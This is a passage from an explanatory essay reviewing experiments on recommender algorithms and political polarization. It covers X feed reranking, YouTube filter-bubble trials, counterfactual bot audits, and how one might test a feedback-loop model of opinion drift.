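The researchers note that a shift of about two points equals roughly three years of the rise in partisan animosity in the United States, but this shift is not a weekly rate. If a constant push built up slowly, its average effect during the week would be about half of its effect at the end. The effects measured in the feed were at least as large as those measured afterwards. This pattern suggests a quick response more than a steady accumulation, although the intervals are wide and the in-feed questions came soon after the affected posts.

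Anger and sadness measured in the feed also changed by about four to five points, but the final survey showed no significant difference in how often people felt them. As with satiation, some of what an experiment measures in the feed may be a passing state rather than a new preference.

Reranking had no significant effect on visits, time spent, reposts or likes. A recommender that learns only from engagement would therefore have had little information to help it detect or counteract the change. The published version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, appeared in *Science* in 2025.

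### Twenty-three minutes of slanted videos

The usual worry about YouTube is a spiral in which recommendations follow a viewer's leanings and strengthen them. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, using a copy of the site they controlled. In four experiments between 2021 and 2024, 8,883 Americans watched real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

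In the first three experiments, each participant began with a "seed" video and then chose up to four more from lists of four recommendations. A balanced recommender offered two videos on each side of the issue, while a slanted one offered three on the same side as the previous video and one on the other. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

Compared with the balanced recommender, the slanted one raised the liberal share of liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points for conservatives. It had little effect on policy attitudes, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The only statistically significant shifts were 0.03 for conservatives and 0.05 for moderates who began with a conservative video, both on the minimum wage in the same experiment. The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04.

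This is a precise null result for a small treatment. With four choices, a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points is a quarter to half of one video per person. Changing the seed video was a stronger treatment because it replaced a whole video and influenced the later recommendations. Among moderates with the slanted recommender, it shifted opinions slightly, and Liu and colleagues report seed effects two or three times as large as the smallest recommender effect they could reliably detect. If influence is proportional to exposure, a quarter or half of a video would often have too small an effect for the experiment to detect.

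The fourth experiment gave participants no choice of videos. They watched a fixed sequence on the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase had no detectable effect, but the side the videos took did affect moderates. Under a linear rule, in which content furthest from a person's view moves them most, the more extreme videos should have had a larger effect. Perhaps the increase was too slight to matter, or people don't respond to extremity as the rule assumes.

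Liu and colleagues closed only part of the loop, because the recommendations depended on the last video but not on the viewer's history, and the session ended before any change of taste could alter later visits. They say they can't rule out effects over months or years, or among a small group of susceptible viewers. They also cite an experiment by Haroon and colleagues on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges increased viewing of balanced news without detectably changing attitudes.

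### Bots in place of users

Bots can isolate the recommender's effect because their behaviour changes only when their programmers change it. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues trained bots on the viewing histories of people from a panel of 87,988 Americans (*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, 2023, published in PNAS in 2024). The histories came from October 2021 to December 2022, and the bots ran in early 2023.

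For each of 125 real watch histories, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then continued with the videos the person watched next. The others followed simple rules, such as always taking the first recommendation in the sidebar. Comparing the first bot with the others separates the effect of the person's choices from the effect of the recommender.

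On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The difference was small for centrist viewers and grew with partisanship. If a person's own choices are a fair measure of x, the recommended content varied less than x did. That would correspond to a slope k between 0 and 1, which makes the loop stable under the anchored rule.

The remainder may not be purely the user's own preference. The real person had used YouTube before the comparison began, and earlier recommendations may have shaped the choices that the first bot copied. The experiment shows that the recommender did not push these viewers further over the next 60 videos, but it can't show what they would have wanted had they never used YouTube.

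Hosseinmardi and colleagues also measured how long earlier viewing affects recommendations. Bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a moderate viewer's history. In the sidebar, far-right recommendations had almost disappeared after about 30 moderate videos, regardless of the length of the earlier history. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 moderate videos.

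On YouTube, a viewer who switched to moderate videos could get different sidebar suggestions fairly soon, although the homepage would take longer to change. A person would have to choose those videos, however, whereas the bots were instructed to watch them. An established lead is much harder to reverse in the click-counting recommender because it keeps a long record, and a history four times as long takes about four times as long to outweigh.

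The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the histories came only from desktop computers. YouTube had also changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce borderline content, so the results don't apply to earlier versions.

Some other audits used bots that blindly followed recommendations, and found ideologically biased suggestions. Studies of real viewing histories, however, found no general movement towards radical videos. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues called this conflict the *amplification paradox* and used simulations to propose an explanation. Extreme videos appeal to few people, so most users who are offered them choose something else, and the recommender learns from those choices to offer such videos less often. A bot that clicks on everything removes this correction. In the equations from control theory, it replaces g, the person's reaction to content, with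 a constant, so the audit is weak evidence of how the loop behaves with a person in it.

### What the null results mean

Switching on X's algorithm and reranking its posts both changed people's answers, so susceptibility is not zero. The changes were modest, about an eighth of a standard deviation for the algorithm and two points out of 100 for the reranking. But even if susceptibility to a single item is weak, preferences can drift a lot when the anchor is also weak, and none of the experiments measured the anchor.

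Trial length matters most for Liu and colleagues, whose participants watched for 23 minutes. It's a less convincing explanation for the null results of switching off. The side test in the chatbot study suggested that half of an effect on opinion fades in about four weeks. At that rate, 70% of the effect should have faded in seven weeks on X and 90% in three months on Meta's platforms. Opinions could return much more slowly than that, but under the anchored rule, they can't rise in seven weeks and then take years to fall after a comparable change of feed.

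Null results are often explained by saturation, meaning that people who have used an algorithm for years may have moved as far as it can move them, so more exposure has no effect. Under the linear rule, though, even a saturated user drifts back once the feed changes. Saturation therefore explains a null result from switching the algorithm off only if something preserves its old influence, such as the user's follow list. This combination fits the results on X better than weak susceptibility does, because weak susceptibility would also have made switching the algorithm on ineffective.

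Whether an experiment finds an effect also depends on which outcome it measures. Seven weeks of X's algorithm changed users' views on Ukraine but not their feelings towards the political parties, while one week of reranking aimed at partisan hostility did change those feelings. In a model where opinions and content have several dimensions, a feed moves an opinion only along the dimensions in which its content changes. An experiment can therefore change a feed greatly and still find no effect on the outcome the researchers measured.

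Averages can also hide drift when users move in opposite directions, as the two readers who swapped opinions did. Liu and colleagues guarded against this by analysing liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, and the polarisation measures in the experiments on X and Meta's platforms would detect some of these patterns. But if two similar people drifted in opposite directions because their early clicks differed, and their movements cancelled out within the group, none of these methods would detect it.

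### Testing a forecast

These experiments estimated the effect of a change in the feed. None of them fitted a model of the closed loop and then used it to forecast opinions left out of the fitting. An effect measured at a single time gives one number, D(T), which the anchored rule can reproduce with many combinations of α, β and γ.

Two measurements would be enough to make a prediction that could fail. The rule implies

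D(2T)/D(T) = 1 + β^T.

If the effect after 14 weeks were 1.3 times the effect after seven, β⁷ would be 0.3. The model would then predict that 30% of the effect remains seven weeks after people return to their old feed, which researchers could test. If much more remained, they would have to add a slowly changing state, such as the follow list, to the model and test it on other users. The forecast should also be more accurate than one that assumes no further change, since the influence rules tested on VKontakte barely improved on a random walk.

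Such a test would need far more people than the experiment on X. If the effect were 0.12 standard deviations after seven weeks, it would grow by less than 0.04 more by week 14. Based on the precision that Gauthier and colleagues achieved with 1,206 users, each of two separate trials would need about 25,000 users to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. Surveying the same people twice would reduce the number needed, because much of the variation between people would cancel out.
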